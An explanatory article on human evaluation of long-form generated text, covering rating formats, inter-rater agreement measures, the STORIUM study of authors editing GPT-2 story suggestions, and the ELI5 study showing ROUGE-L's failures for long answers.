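# Human evaluation of long-form text: what studies of question answering and story generation have found

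## Long-form text and the ways people are asked to judge it

In long-form generation, a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives) writes free text of a paragraph or more, such as an explanation, a research report or a short story. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) excludes translation and computer code. By that definition, about half of the papers at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2025 dealt with long-form generation.

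In human evaluation of long-form text, people read the text and judge it. These raters may be students, experts with relevant training (such as language teachers, subject specialists or writers), or crowd workers, whom researchers hire for small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Much of the difficulty lies in choices researchers make before the rating starts, especially what to ask the raters and how to tell whether their answers are meaningful.

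### Answers, stories and shared stories

Long-form question answering means answering an open question with an explanation of a paragraph or more, often with the help of retrieved documents. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, built the first large collection for this task from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations that a small child could follow. One user asked how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems, and the 327-word answer covers the animal's rough nervous system, short life and watery body. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, define the task more narrowly. They require the question to express one well-defined need for information, and they exclude requests for personal advice, recommendations or creative writing. Student raters who applied this definition to a batch of harder questions still agreed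 only moderately on which ones fitted it.

In story generation, a model writes a story from a prompt, which may be a bare premise or a page of instructions. The idea is much older than language models. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, trace it to SAGA II, a 1960 program that produced short Western plays by choosing randomly among pre-written branches. Today a person might ask a chatbot for a comic story about a film director's morning routine and receive a few hundred words.

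If that person then asks for the same morning as a mock nature documentary, the task becomes interactive story generation, in which a person's edits, choices or messages shape what the model writes next. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, looked for this behaviour in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Of the English prompts with at least 20 words, 10.8% asked for stories, and many users returned to the same prompt repeatedly to swap a character or redirect the plot. Tests that give a model each prompt on a fixed list only once don't capture this behaviour. Researchers have also built stricter versions of interactive story generation for the laboratory. In one from 2018, a person and a model took turns adding a sentence until the story had ten.

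### Why readers set the standard

A question that calls for a long answer can have many acceptable ones. In ELI5, 63% of the questions had at least one upvoted forum answer besides the one the researchers kept as the reference text (a human-written text for the same prompt). Part of the reason is that much of a long answer is material the writer can choose freely. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, a 2022 study of three collections of long answers, found that around half of the sentences did something other than answer the question directly, such as give an example or add background. Story writers have even more choice. Scholars of narrative distinguish the events of a story from how it is told, and two good stories can share the same events but tell them in completely different ways.

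Researchers cannot judge a long text by its similarity to a reference text, and scores that count shared words do this badly. Stronger models make the comparison even less suitable because, as Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation*, similarity to a human text no longer measures quality if the model's text may be better. Researchers therefore have to ask readers. They also use readers' judgements in meta-evaluation, where they test an automatic score or a model judge (a language model used as a rater) by checking how well its results match those of people.

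How much authority readers have depends on what they are judging. A rater can be wrong about a fact, such as whether jellyfish have nerves. But whether a story is moving depends on its effect on readers, so a rater who isn't moved by it has not made a mistake.

### Scores, choices and checklists

In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read closely, the most common tasks were yes/no judgements (26%), pairwise comparisons (22%), Likert ratings (22%) and other numeric scales (21%). Ranking was much less common (3%).

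For a Likert rating, the rater reads a text and scores it, usually from 1 to 5, for a named quality such as coherence. Because each text gets its own score, a researcher can see that a whole batch is poor, which comparing the texts with each other would not reveal. However, the points on the scale have no fixed size. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that anyone who averages such scores assumes the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and one defended it.

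They also prove that averaging ratings can reverse a rater's real preference. Suppose a rater privately values every story from system X at 3.0, half of the stories from system Y at 2.1 and the other half at 3.1. The rater prefers X on average, by 3.0 to 2.6. But if the rater rounds up to whole points, X averages 3 and Y averages 3.5. This can happen only when the two systems are less than a point apart, but a new system is often only a small improvement on the last. Some raters may also be stricter than others. Agreed examples of the best and worst stories would fix both ends of the scale for every rater, but no such examples exist.

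Yes/no questions such as "Is this answer correct?" show the share of texts that pass, which is easy to interpret. They fit a single claim better than a long text, since a rater who finds one false sentence among ten sound ones has no good way to answer.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. This is easier than scoring because the rater doesn't have to apply the same standard from one text to the next, an argument that *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes about dialogue systems. The result shows which text is better, but not whether either is good. In a 2019 study by Fan and colleagues, which used models that are now obsolete, crowd workers compared answers from a model that wrote its own text with answers from a system that copied sentences from web pages. They preferred the written answers in 57%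 of pairs. But when the researchers checked a small sample against the source documents, they found that only 19% of the written answers were fully accurate, compared with 40% of the copied ones.

When people choose between two texts, their choice doesn't show why they preferred one. Jahan and colleagues tried to infer the reasons by automatically scoring answers on nine qualities and fitting the scores to people's choices. Coherence and completeness influenced choices most, and factual accuracy mattered only moderately. Counting wins also leaves out how much better each winning text was, so a system can win more often than its rival and still occasionally fail disastrously.

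The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from six with four systems to 45 with ten. Ranking reduces the number of tasks because the rater orders several texts at once, but the rater must keep all of those long texts in mind, and the ranking doesn't show how much better one text is than the next.

A rubric is a written list of criteria or required points against which a rater scores a text. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) describes an early related method for summaries, called the Pyramid method. Researchers break a reference summary into units of content, and raters check which units a new summary contains. The result shows exactly what is missing. However, its value depends on the quality of the list, and a good answer that takes an unforeseen approach will score poorly. For stories, the required points are hard to specify. Liu and colleagues prefer separate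 measures for individual attributes of a narrative to a single score for its quality.

### Text on the page and text in use

In all of these formats, a rater usually reads a finished text that someone else asked for. Researchers can instead watch people use a model and record what they do, how they feel about it and how well they manage their task. The evaluation form in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal text, calls these two approaches intrinsic evaluation, which disregards the text's effects, and extrinsic evaluation, which measures them. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, evaluated financial summaries extrinsically by giving them to investors and measuring how much money the resulting trades made.

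The two approaches can give different answers. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and one rival. The version that answered quiz questions worst on its own was the best assistant for people answering questions on nutrition. Crossword solvers found another version clearly the most helpful, but it significantly improved their accuracy in only one of five puzzles. Such reversals were a minority of the results, and the models are now outdated, but Reiter cites a 2026 study that found a similar gap. Models in that study handled health queries well when they received a written scenario or talked to a simulated patient, but did much worse with real people, who often explain themselves unclearly.

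When a user and a model write a story together, someone who reads only the final version cannot know how many suggestions the user rejected or whether the user still felt that the story was theirs. Watching the user write reveals some of this, but the outcome then depends on the user's skill and the design of the interface as well as on the model.

### Measuring agreement

Whatever the format, researchers usually want to know whether different raters reach the same verdict. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is a raw percentage, which overstates agreement because it includes matches that happen by chance. Fan and colleagues sorted their five-point fluency scores into positive, neutral and negative, and reported that at least two of the three crowd workers agreed almost 100% of the time. Three people choosing among three options at random would produce at least one match 78% of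 the time. A more informative result is that all three workers agreed in about 60% of cases for most systems, compared with the 11% expected from random choice.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, builds this correction in for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater picks each option. If two raters compare pairs of answers and each picks the left-hand answer half of the time, they would both pick left in 25% of cases by chance and both pick right in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 70% of the pairs, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

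Now let two raters judge 100 texts as good or bad. They agree on 90 of them, and each calls 95 good. These totals leave only one way to fill in the counts:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 90 | 5 |
| Rater A: bad | 5 | 0 |

Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real studies. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the extraction of legal reasoning from court rulings, the scores for the form of the summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *MARCH* (2025) reports a similar case with long answers, where nearly every rater said "Yes" to the question about quality, and dismisses the low kappa as a distortion. That seems to me too hasty as a general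 rule, because the two raters in the table never agreed that a text was bad. They did agree on 90% of the batch, but the batch provides no evidence that they can recognise a bad text.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each text it takes the share of rater pairs that agree (if two raters say good and one says bad, one pair in three), averages these shares over all the texts, and then applies the same correction for chance. Every text needs the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't have that requirement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha can also take into account the distance between ratings, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

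Kendall's tau measures whether two raters put the same items in the same order. Without ties, it is the difference between the number of pairs they put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two raters rank four stories and differ only over which of the middle two is better, five pairs match and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Researchers often use it to compare a model judge's ranking of systems with a human one. Tau doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match, so a rater who gives three stories 5, 4 and 3 and a rater who gives them 3, 2 and 1 have a perfect tau even though they disagree on every story's score.

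### Careless raters or different readers

By a convention that goes back to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, researchers should treat data with agreement between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative and discard anything lower. Low agreement also leads people to suspect the raters or their instructions, with good reason. James notes that flat payment per task rewards speed over care, and Reiter warns that crowd workers may hand the whole job to a chatbot, though that could well raise agreement.

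Raters may also disagree because they differ in how they use language and what they know. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, argue that high agreement is not always desirable. They had raters judge short questions about a passage, most of them written by people, and revised the guidelines over several pilot rounds to try to increase agreement. In the last round, agreement among seven raters was still below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11. When the raters discussed their answers, many of their differences proved reasonable. A British rater disliked "what city" where he would have written "which city". A garbled question about the incarnations of a Time Lord made sense only to raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers fear that guidelines strict enough to suppress such differences would reward systems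 for a narrow and unnatural kind of language. They propose setting an upper as well as a lower limit on agreement for each task, since very high agreement may mean that the instructions left the raters nothing to judge.

The evidence is limited because the last round covered only ten questions and the texts were single sentences, though longer texts presumably leave more room for taste. One of the five listed sources of disagreement, attention to detail, also looks more like carelessness than a difference in values. Some raters failed to notice that one question called the Palace of the Four Winds the "Palace of Four Windows".

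A single agreement score cannot separate the two explanations, as Mei and colleagues also observe. Only about half of the papers they read that used more than one rater reported a score. Amidei and colleagues suggest checking whether each rater's own scores are consistent. A rater who gives the same story a 2 on Monday and a 5 on Friday is adding noise, whereas two raters who consistently give it a 2 and a 5 probably want different things from a story. When a question has a factual answer, even a stable disagreement means at least one rater is wrong, and the researcher still has to find out which.

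## STORIUM: authors judge suggestions for their own stories

A rater with a stake in a text has less reason to judge it carelessly. People writing a story have such a stake, because they know the characters and the plot, and a bad continuation wastes their time. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) built an evaluation on this idea in *STORIUM*. They used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to suggest continuations to authors on Storium, a website where people write stories together as a game. They then recorded which words the authors kept and asked them for ratings.

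Earlier writing assistants also let people edit a machine's suggestions. Creative Help, a program from 2015, searched a large collection of existing stories for a next sentence whenever a writer asked for one, and its developers treated fewer edits as a sign of a more helpful suggestion. In *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop*, the 2018 experiment where a person and a model took turns, Clark, Ross and colleagues let writers change or delete whatever the model contributed. Nine people wrote stories with the model and nine wrote alone, all about cartoons the researchers had picked. On Storium, authors were working on stories they wanted to write anyway.

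### Short suggestions for long stories

In a Storium game, one player is the narrator and each of the others plays a character. The narrator sets a scene and poses a challenge, and the players respond with short entries from their characters' points of view. They also play cards that describe a character's strengths, weaknesses, goals or possessions. In one game, the player of a character named Adira Makarova answered the challenge "Disrupt the Germans" with the strength card "Deadly Aim", and then had to write what happened.

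Akoury and colleagues collected 5,743 public stories from January 2015 to August 2019. The average story has 19,278 tokens (here, roughly words and punctuation marks) in 78 entries, compared with 735 in a widely used collection of stories from Reddit. Only 586 of the stories were complete. The rules don't require entries to follow the cards, but graduate students who checked 235 entries found that 77% reflected the card and 80% dealt with the challenge.

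The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these stories. Their version could process only 1,024 tokens at once, about a twentieth of an average story, so they selected the current challenge and cards, the character's biography, the scene's introduction and the previous entry. They set the length of each with an algorithm that Apple uses to arrange items on a phone screen. In a trial of four versions of the model, authors gave the best ratings to the one that used both the previous entry and this algorithm, but its average for relevance was only 2.7 out of 5.

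Authors in the trial also reported that the longer continuations often drifted into unrelated and incoherent sentences, so the researchers cut every output to at most four sentences. In the main study, authors therefore judged whether a few sentences suited a story of many thousands of words. Their ratings can't show whether GPT-2 could have sustained a story by itself. They also don't cover a whole interactive session, which NARRA-Gym later tried to evaluate.

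### From request to rating

An author who wanted a suggestion pressed a button and received one. The author could then delete any part of it and add new text before publishing the entry. On publication, the site asked for four Likert ratings of the generated text, from 1 to 5:

- relevance, or how well it fitted the story so far
- fluency, or whether it was grammatical
- coherence, or whether its sentences followed logically
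- likability, or how enjoyable it was

Akoury and colleagues used this cycle to compare two ways of choosing words from the same model. At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next token. Top-k sampling picks at random from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 90%, so the set is larger when more continuations are plausible. Over three months from late February 2020, authors supplied about 200 ratings and 175 edited entries for each method.

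### Counting the words an author keeps

The researchers turned the edits into a score called User Story Edit Ratings, or USER. If X is the generated text and Y is the entry that the author published, then:

USER(X, Y) = |MATCH(X, Y)| / |X|

The vertical bars stand for length, so the score is the share of the generated text that the author kept. To find the matches, a program looks for the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts share. It then searches the text before and after that run separately in the same way, until it finds no more matches. A run counts only if it contains at least one word that isn't a stopword (a very common word such as "the" or "of").

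Suppose the model suggests this sentence, which has 12 words:

"Adira steadied the rifle and waited until the convoy reached the bridge."

The author publishes this instead:

"Adira steadied her breath and waited until the trucks slowed near the river."

The longest run the texts share is the four words "and waited until the". Before it, they share "Adira steadied", which adds two. After it, they share only "the", which doesn't count. USER is therefore 6 / 12, or 50 on a scale of 100. Text the author adds doesn't affect the score, because the number of matching words is divided by the length of the suggestion. If an author kept the whole sentence and added 500 words around it, the model would get 100.

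Now suppose the author likes the idea of an ambush at the bridge but prefers to describe it differently:

"She kept her gun level. Nobody would fire before those trucks were over water."

The event came from the model's suggestion, and the whole scene may now depend on it, but USER is 0 because the two texts have no words in common. The score would be the same if the author had deleted the suggestion and written about something unrelated.

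### What the authors kept

Authors deleted most of the suggested text. The average USER score was 15.6 for top-k sampling and 9.9 for nucleus sampling. Authors also rated top-k text higher on all four qualities, with the widest gap in coherence (3.41 against 2.96). Fluency had the highest average rating under both methods and relevance the lowest, at 2.55 for top-k and 2.47 for nucleus. GPT-2 had learned grammatical English from a large amount of text, but its input could hold very little of the story it was continuing. These scores are from 2020, and current models can take an entire story of this length as input.

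Relevance was also the quality most closely related to how much of a suggestion authors kept. Its correlation with USER was 0.51 for top-k sampling and 0.39 for nucleus sampling. The correlations for fluency were only 0.13 and 0.23, and the lower one could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the suggestions were grammatical, so authors had little reason to choose between them on grammar.

Squaring the two correlations shows that differences in relevance ratings account for about 26% of the variation in USER under top-k sampling and 15% under nucleus sampling. The paper's conclusion calls the correlation with relevance strong, which somewhat overstates it. The same person also edited and rated each suggestion at about the same time, so some of the correlation may come from a single impression that affected both the edits and the rating.

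USER also didn't predict the ratings better than ROUGE-L, an existing score designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Akoury and colleagues object that scattered stopwords can raise this score in long texts. But when they removed the stopwords, ROUGE-L correlated with relevance at 0.52 and 0.38, almost exactly like USER. They argue that USER will distinguish better between strong models because its scores are lower, but low scores don't guarantee that. The gap between the two sampling methods was about six points under USER and eight under ROUGE-L, although it was proportionally larger under USER.

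Authors kept 29.5% of the proper nouns that the model generated but only 13.5% of the other words. The first figure overstates how much the model helped, because 63% of the names they kept were already in the story and authors would have used them anyway. The remaining names often belonged to new characters, and authors said in interviews that they found these useful.

Akoury and colleagues interviewed ten authors. Nine said relevance most needed to improve, and four pointed out that the model made up facts and introduced new characters. Three said the model had inspired them or given them usable text, mostly names for people and places. Some authors treated the system as a curiosity and assembled stories entirely from its unedited output. Each of those entries would have scored 100, so the researchers removed these games from the data by hand. USER depends on authors trying to write a good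 story, and some authors on Storium were not.

### The same model on Mechanical Turk

To see whether paid raters would reach similar judgements, the researchers gave crowd workers on Mechanical Turk 100 continuations from each sampling method, and three workers judged each continuation. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of 99%. The workers couldn't read a whole story for every task, so the researchers showed them the same extract the model had received.

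Agreement was very low. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across the four qualities and two methods, and even for fluency it was only 0.17 and 0.11. In another run, the researchers showed workers the generated text alone and dropped the question about relevance. For top-k sampling, the average ratings were as follows, with kappa in brackets:

| Quality | Authors | Workers with context | Workers without context |
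|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.96 | 3.59 (0.17) | 4.01 (0.46) |
| Coherence | 3.41 | 3.50 (0.10) | 3.63 (0.27) |
| Likability | 3.32 | 3.27 (0.07) | 3.28 (0.12) |
| Relevance | 2.55 | 3.32 (0.09) | not asked |

When workers had the context, their four average ratings fell between 3.27 and 3.59, while the authors' ranged from 2.55 to 3.96. The workers' average for relevance was 3.32, close to their other averages, although authors considered relevance the model's main weakness. People would produce similarly flat scores if they chose a number just above the middle of the scale without reading much.

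Mechanical Turk's record of working time did not reveal this. It showed an average of ten minutes per task, which is plenty of time to read an extract and a short continuation. But when Akoury and colleagues looked at the time between a worker's submissions, they found that workers accepted several tasks at once, waited a few minutes and then submitted them in quick succession. If a worker opens ten tasks at noon, submits one at 12:09 and then another every 20 seconds until 12:12, the record will show between 9 and 12 minutes for each task and 105 minutes in total, although only 12 minutes have passed. The researchers concluded that most workers had not read the context. A later study comparing crowd workers with language teachers examined the problem again.

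The pay may have made matters worse. Workers received $0.50 per task, which the researchers set by assuming two minutes of work at $15 an hour. An extract of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 words, which takes about three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and rating it took additional time. Anyone who read a full extract carefully would have earned well below the intended rate.

The workers' high relevance scores may reflect missing context as well as carelessness. Workers saw only what the model saw, while an author knows the entire story. If a continuation brings back a character who died 30 entries earlier, the author notices, but if the extract doesn't mention the death, even a careful worker would rate relevance too high. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Better pay and stricter checks might make workers read the extract, but wouldn't give them the 18,000 tokens it leaves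 out.

Removing the context improved agreement on fluency, where kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for top-k and from 0.11 to 0.33 for nucleus. Agreement on coherence also improved, though barely for nucleus (from 0.20 to 0.23), and agreement on likability stayed low. The average fluency ratings also came very close to the authors' ratings. The fluency results make sense, because raters don't need the rest of a story to judge the grammar of four sentences. But the researchers obtained the higher agreement partly by dropping the hardest question, which was also the one that mattered most to authors. Designing the task purely to maximise kappa would have produced a test that couldn't detect the model's main fault.

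Kappa can't be calculated for the authors' ratings because each suggestion had only one author, so nobody knows whether a second person with the same knowledge of the story would have given the same ratings. The evidence for trusting them is indirect, in that they roughly match the authors' edits and what the authors said in interviews. Fleiss' kappa is also harsh on a five-point scale because, unlike alpha, it ignores the distance between ratings. And the workers who saw the context rated top-k sampling above nucleus sampling on all four qualities, as the authors did. The workers' margins were tiny (0.05 to 0.12 points), but someone who only wanted to choose between the two methods would have made the same choice from either group's ratings.

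There is some evidence that authors and outsiders would disagree even if everyone read carefully. In the 2018 study, Clark and colleagues asked writers to rate their own finished stories and had nine crowd workers rate each one. Averaging nine ratings should remove much of the noise from individual carelessness, but the averages barely correlated with the writers' own scores for creativity (0.08), entertainment (0.07) or how much they liked the story (0.04). The correlations were higher for coherence (0.31) and grammar (0.41). Writers who had worked alone rated their stories as more creative than writers who had used the model did (5.30 versus 4.30 on a seven-point scale), but crowd workers saw no difference. These results are tentative because there were only 18 writers and more of the experienced ones worked alone, but they fit the suggestion by Amidei and colleagues that some disagreement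 comes from what raters value.

### The price of invested raters

Storium's users rated suggestions for free, but slowly. They gave roughly 400 ratings in three months, or between four and five a day, for two variants of one model. The crowd workers' 600 judgements in the run with context cost $300 before fees, and a researcher can collect that many far more quickly. Akoury and colleagues acknowledge that their platform doesn't suit anyone who needs immediate results. They opened it to other researchers, but its users mainly want text in the Storium format, so it's a poor place to test a model built for other kinds of story.

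The authors also selected themselves, since they belonged to a small community that enjoys a particular kind of role-playing fiction and chose to request machine-written text. Authors who disliked the idea, or who gave up after one bad suggestion, would have contributed few ratings or none. If a few enthusiasts supplied many of the 200 ratings per method, the averages reflect their taste more than that of authors in general.

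The design also could not show the same author both methods at the same point in a story. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Clark and Smith, 2021) made the task a pairwise comparison. Crowd workers wrote a short story, and on every second turn they chose between suggestions from two different models, edited the one they chose and continued. When the models were GPT-2 and Fusion, an older model, writers chose GPT-2's suggestion in 65.7% of pairs and kept more of its text.

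The result was less clear for the two sampling methods that STORIUM had compared. Writers chose top-k slightly more often (53.4%) but kept slightly more of the nucleus suggestions (USER scores of 63.6 against 62.2). Neither difference was statistically significant, so top-k did not have the clear lead here that it had on Storium.

### Edits as evidence of quality

The USER scores in Clark and Smith's study ranged from 60.7 to 71.8, several times higher than on Storium, although three of the four systems were again versions of GPT-2. Their writers had already rejected the worse of two suggestions, and had started the story only minutes earlier, so there was little plot for a suggestion to contradict. Each suggestion was also a single turn of at most 260 characters. Because of these differences, a USER score from one study is almost no guide to a model's quality in another. Acceptance rates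 are also hard to compare. In *CoAuthor* (2022), a collection of 1,445 writing sessions with GPT-3, writers accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time, but they had five to choose from whenever they asked.

Writers do sometimes take an assistant's ideas and reword them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a short opinion piece about social media with a GPT-3-based assistant that deliberately argued for one side. They then interviewed 19 writers while replaying each session. One writer said of the suggestions they had accepted and edited, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote an argument against it. In a separate analysis of 1,291 sessions, the topics that the assistant raised also appeared more often in people's essays, even when the researchers controlled for text that people had accepted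 directly. Fiction writers may behave differently, but USER would not count any of this influence.

*CoAuthor* makes the same objection to counting edits and partly addresses it by tracing whether writers reuse names from suggestions. In its stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers later reused 20% of those names. In one story about a shapeshifter, GPT-3 mentioned a specialist called Dr. John, and the writer built the next part of the plot around replacing him. Tracing names misses ideas without names. It also covers only accepted suggestions, so it can't detect inspiration from the ones writers dismissed.

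Another remedy is to compare meanings. *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (2026) supplements edit distance with scores from models that represent similar meanings by similar numbers. Such a score would probably detect the reworded ambush at the bridge, but it would be less reliable for looser influence, which may be common in creative work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) had 47 participants, and those who said they had used a suggestion often described it as help with direction or framing. In the creative task, their text moved significantly closer to the suggestion only in its emotional tone.

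Edits can also reflect what people believe about a text. In a randomised trial reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), subject specialists revised scientific abstracts for an imaginary conference. When they didn't know where an abstract came from, they changed human-written ones more than AI-generated ones, which they found more readable. When they were told the source, they edited both kinds by similar amounts. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept abstracts from either source, so the extra edits don't show that the human-written abstracts were worse. On Storium, authors always knew that a machine had written the suggestion, so the Storium study can't show how much of their deleting was a reaction to that.

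Edits are a more direct measure of labour. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the CoAuthor logs to check several measures against the time writers spent revising a suggestion. Plain edit distance, which counts the characters a writer inserts, deletes or replaces, correlated with editing time at 0.59, and a version that gives more weight to changes of fact or meaning reached 0.69. The paper keeps this measure separate from whether the writer accepts a suggestion, because a writer may accept a promising sentence and then spend a long time repairing it.

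Edits are better evidence of quality when the editor's job is to improve the text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes an automatic scorer of writing quality trained on drafts from before and after expert writers revised them. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to test passages one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the training data included no partly revised drafts. A Storium author has a different job, and may delete a well-written sentence because it contradicts the plot, for example by sending a character to a city that burned down two scenes earlier.

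## ELI5: students compare paragraph-long answers

Unlike an author on Storium, who knew the story better than any other potential rater, someone who rates an explanation of jet trails or the British monarchy may know no more about the subject than the person who asked. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, ran into this problem with a system that had just taken first place on a public leaderboard for ELI5, the collection of questions from Reddit. They found that the leaderboard's score was a very poor measure of answer quality, and they asked students to compare the answers instead.

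### The system at the top of the leaderboard

ELI5 contains about 272,000 questions, such as "Why are almost all boats white?" and "How do shampoo and conditioner work?" The human answers average 130 words. The KILT leaderboard adds Wikipedia pages that people have marked as supporting those answers, so it can also score how well a system finds documents.

Krishna and colleagues' system had two parts. A retriever turned the question and every paragraph of Wikipedia into lists of numbers, and picked the seven paragraphs whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator then took the question and those paragraphs as input and wrote the answer. The generator had 486 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is very small by current standards. It was trained on about 28,000 books published before 1919, and then on ELI5.

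KILT ranks systems by a combined score. An answer gets its ordinary score for similarity to human answers if the retriever's top choice is one of the marked pages, and zero otherwise. *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021), Google's announcement of the work, reports a combined score of 2.36 for the new system and 1.9 for the previous leader. The combined score doesn't measure whether the generator used the page, so a team could still do well by attaching a good retriever to a generator that ignores the pages it finds.

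### How ROUGE-L misled

The similarity score was ROUGE-L, which Akoury and colleagues had also tried on Storium. If the longest sequence that two texts share, with gaps allowed, has L words, the generated answer has m words and the reference text has n, the usual version is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Researchers normally multiply this by 100, and if a question has several reference texts, the best match counts.

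Suppose the reference text for the question about boats is "White paint reflects sunlight and keeps the boat cool." One system answers, "Pale colours absorb less heat, so the cabin stays comfortable." This is much the same explanation, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the", so it scores 2 × 1 / (10 + 9), or about 11 out of 100. Another system answers, "White paint attracts fish and keeps the boat busy." This is nonsense, but it shares six words in the same order and scores 2 × 6 / (9 + 9), or about 67.

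With paragraph-long answers, almost any two texts share a long scattered sequence of common words, so good and bad answers end up with similar scores. Krishna and colleagues demonstrated this with texts that made no attempt to answer the question:

| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A human answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
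| The system's answer | 24.4 |

Two earlier systems that also used retrieved documents scored 16.1 and 18.5 on the same questions, both lower than five copies of the question. On the leaderboard's hidden test questions, copying scored 16.9, slightly below the better of the two systems (17.4) but above the other.

Human answers may score low partly because Reddit users can read the existing answers before they write, and may deliberately add something different. When the researchers compared the two most similar human answers to each question, the score rose to 26.2, above the system's, so ROUGE-L doesn't always rank the system above people. But five copies of a question score within about a point of a real answer to it, so ROUGE-L can't be measuring how well the question was answered.

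In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) later checked ROUGE against the human judgements that Krishna and colleagues had collected. In 419 pairs of one human and one model answer, ROUGE gave the higher score to the answer the rater preferred only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Even so, Jahan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evaluation on collections like ELI5 still generally relies on comparison with reference texts.

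### Swapping in random documents

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether their generator used the paragraphs that the retriever found. They left the generator unchanged and replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. If a generator gets its facts from documents, its answer about jet trails should be much worse when the documents are about something else.

ROUGE-L fell only slightly, from 24.4 to 24.2, when the generator was given random paragraphs instead of relevant ones. In answers based on relevant paragraphs, 52.3% of the words also appeared in those paragraphs. In answers based on random paragraphs, 51.2% of the words appeared in the relevant ones, which the generator had not been given.

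One likely reason is that the model could often answer from memory, because it had trained on answers to nearly the same questions. The researchers had crowd workers compare 300 of the questions reserved for evaluation with similar questions in the training data, then checked the labels by hand. At least 81% of the 300 had a paraphrase in the training data.

But the researchers had just shown that ROUGE-L barely distinguishes an answer from a repeated question. An unchanged score therefore didn't mean the answers were equally good, so the researchers needed people to compare them.

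### Twenty volunteers

Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, compared the answers. They saw a question and two answers in random order, and chose the one that answered the question better, or a tie. They could also say which answer was more coherent and which was more factually correct, but the researchers told those with little time to prioritize the first judgment. Raters could use a search engine, preferably only to consult Wikipedia. They reported spending about two minutes per pair on average.

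The researchers tested two versions of the system, which differed in how freely the generator chose its words. Both used nucleus sampling, one with a total probability of 60% and the other with 90%. For the main question, the raters' choices were:

| Answers compared | Sampling total | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents v random documents | 60% | 78 (40%) | 64 (33%) | 51 |
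| Relevant documents v random documents | 90% | 52 (31%) | 63 (37%) | 54 |
| Model v longest human answer | 60% | 29 (14%) | 138 (68%) | 36 |
| Model v longest human answer | 90% | 49 (17%) | 203 (72%) | 31 |

Relevant documents came out slightly ahead at one setting and slightly behind at the other. Where they were ahead, they won 78 of the 142 choices that weren't ties, against 64. If raters had no real preference, relevant documents would win 71 on average, with a standard error of √142 / 2, or about 6.0. The actual count is seven higher, or about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

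For the human answers, the choices split 138 to 29. An even split of these 167 choices would be 83.5 each, with a standard error of about 6.5. The result is about 8.4 standard errors from an even split, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

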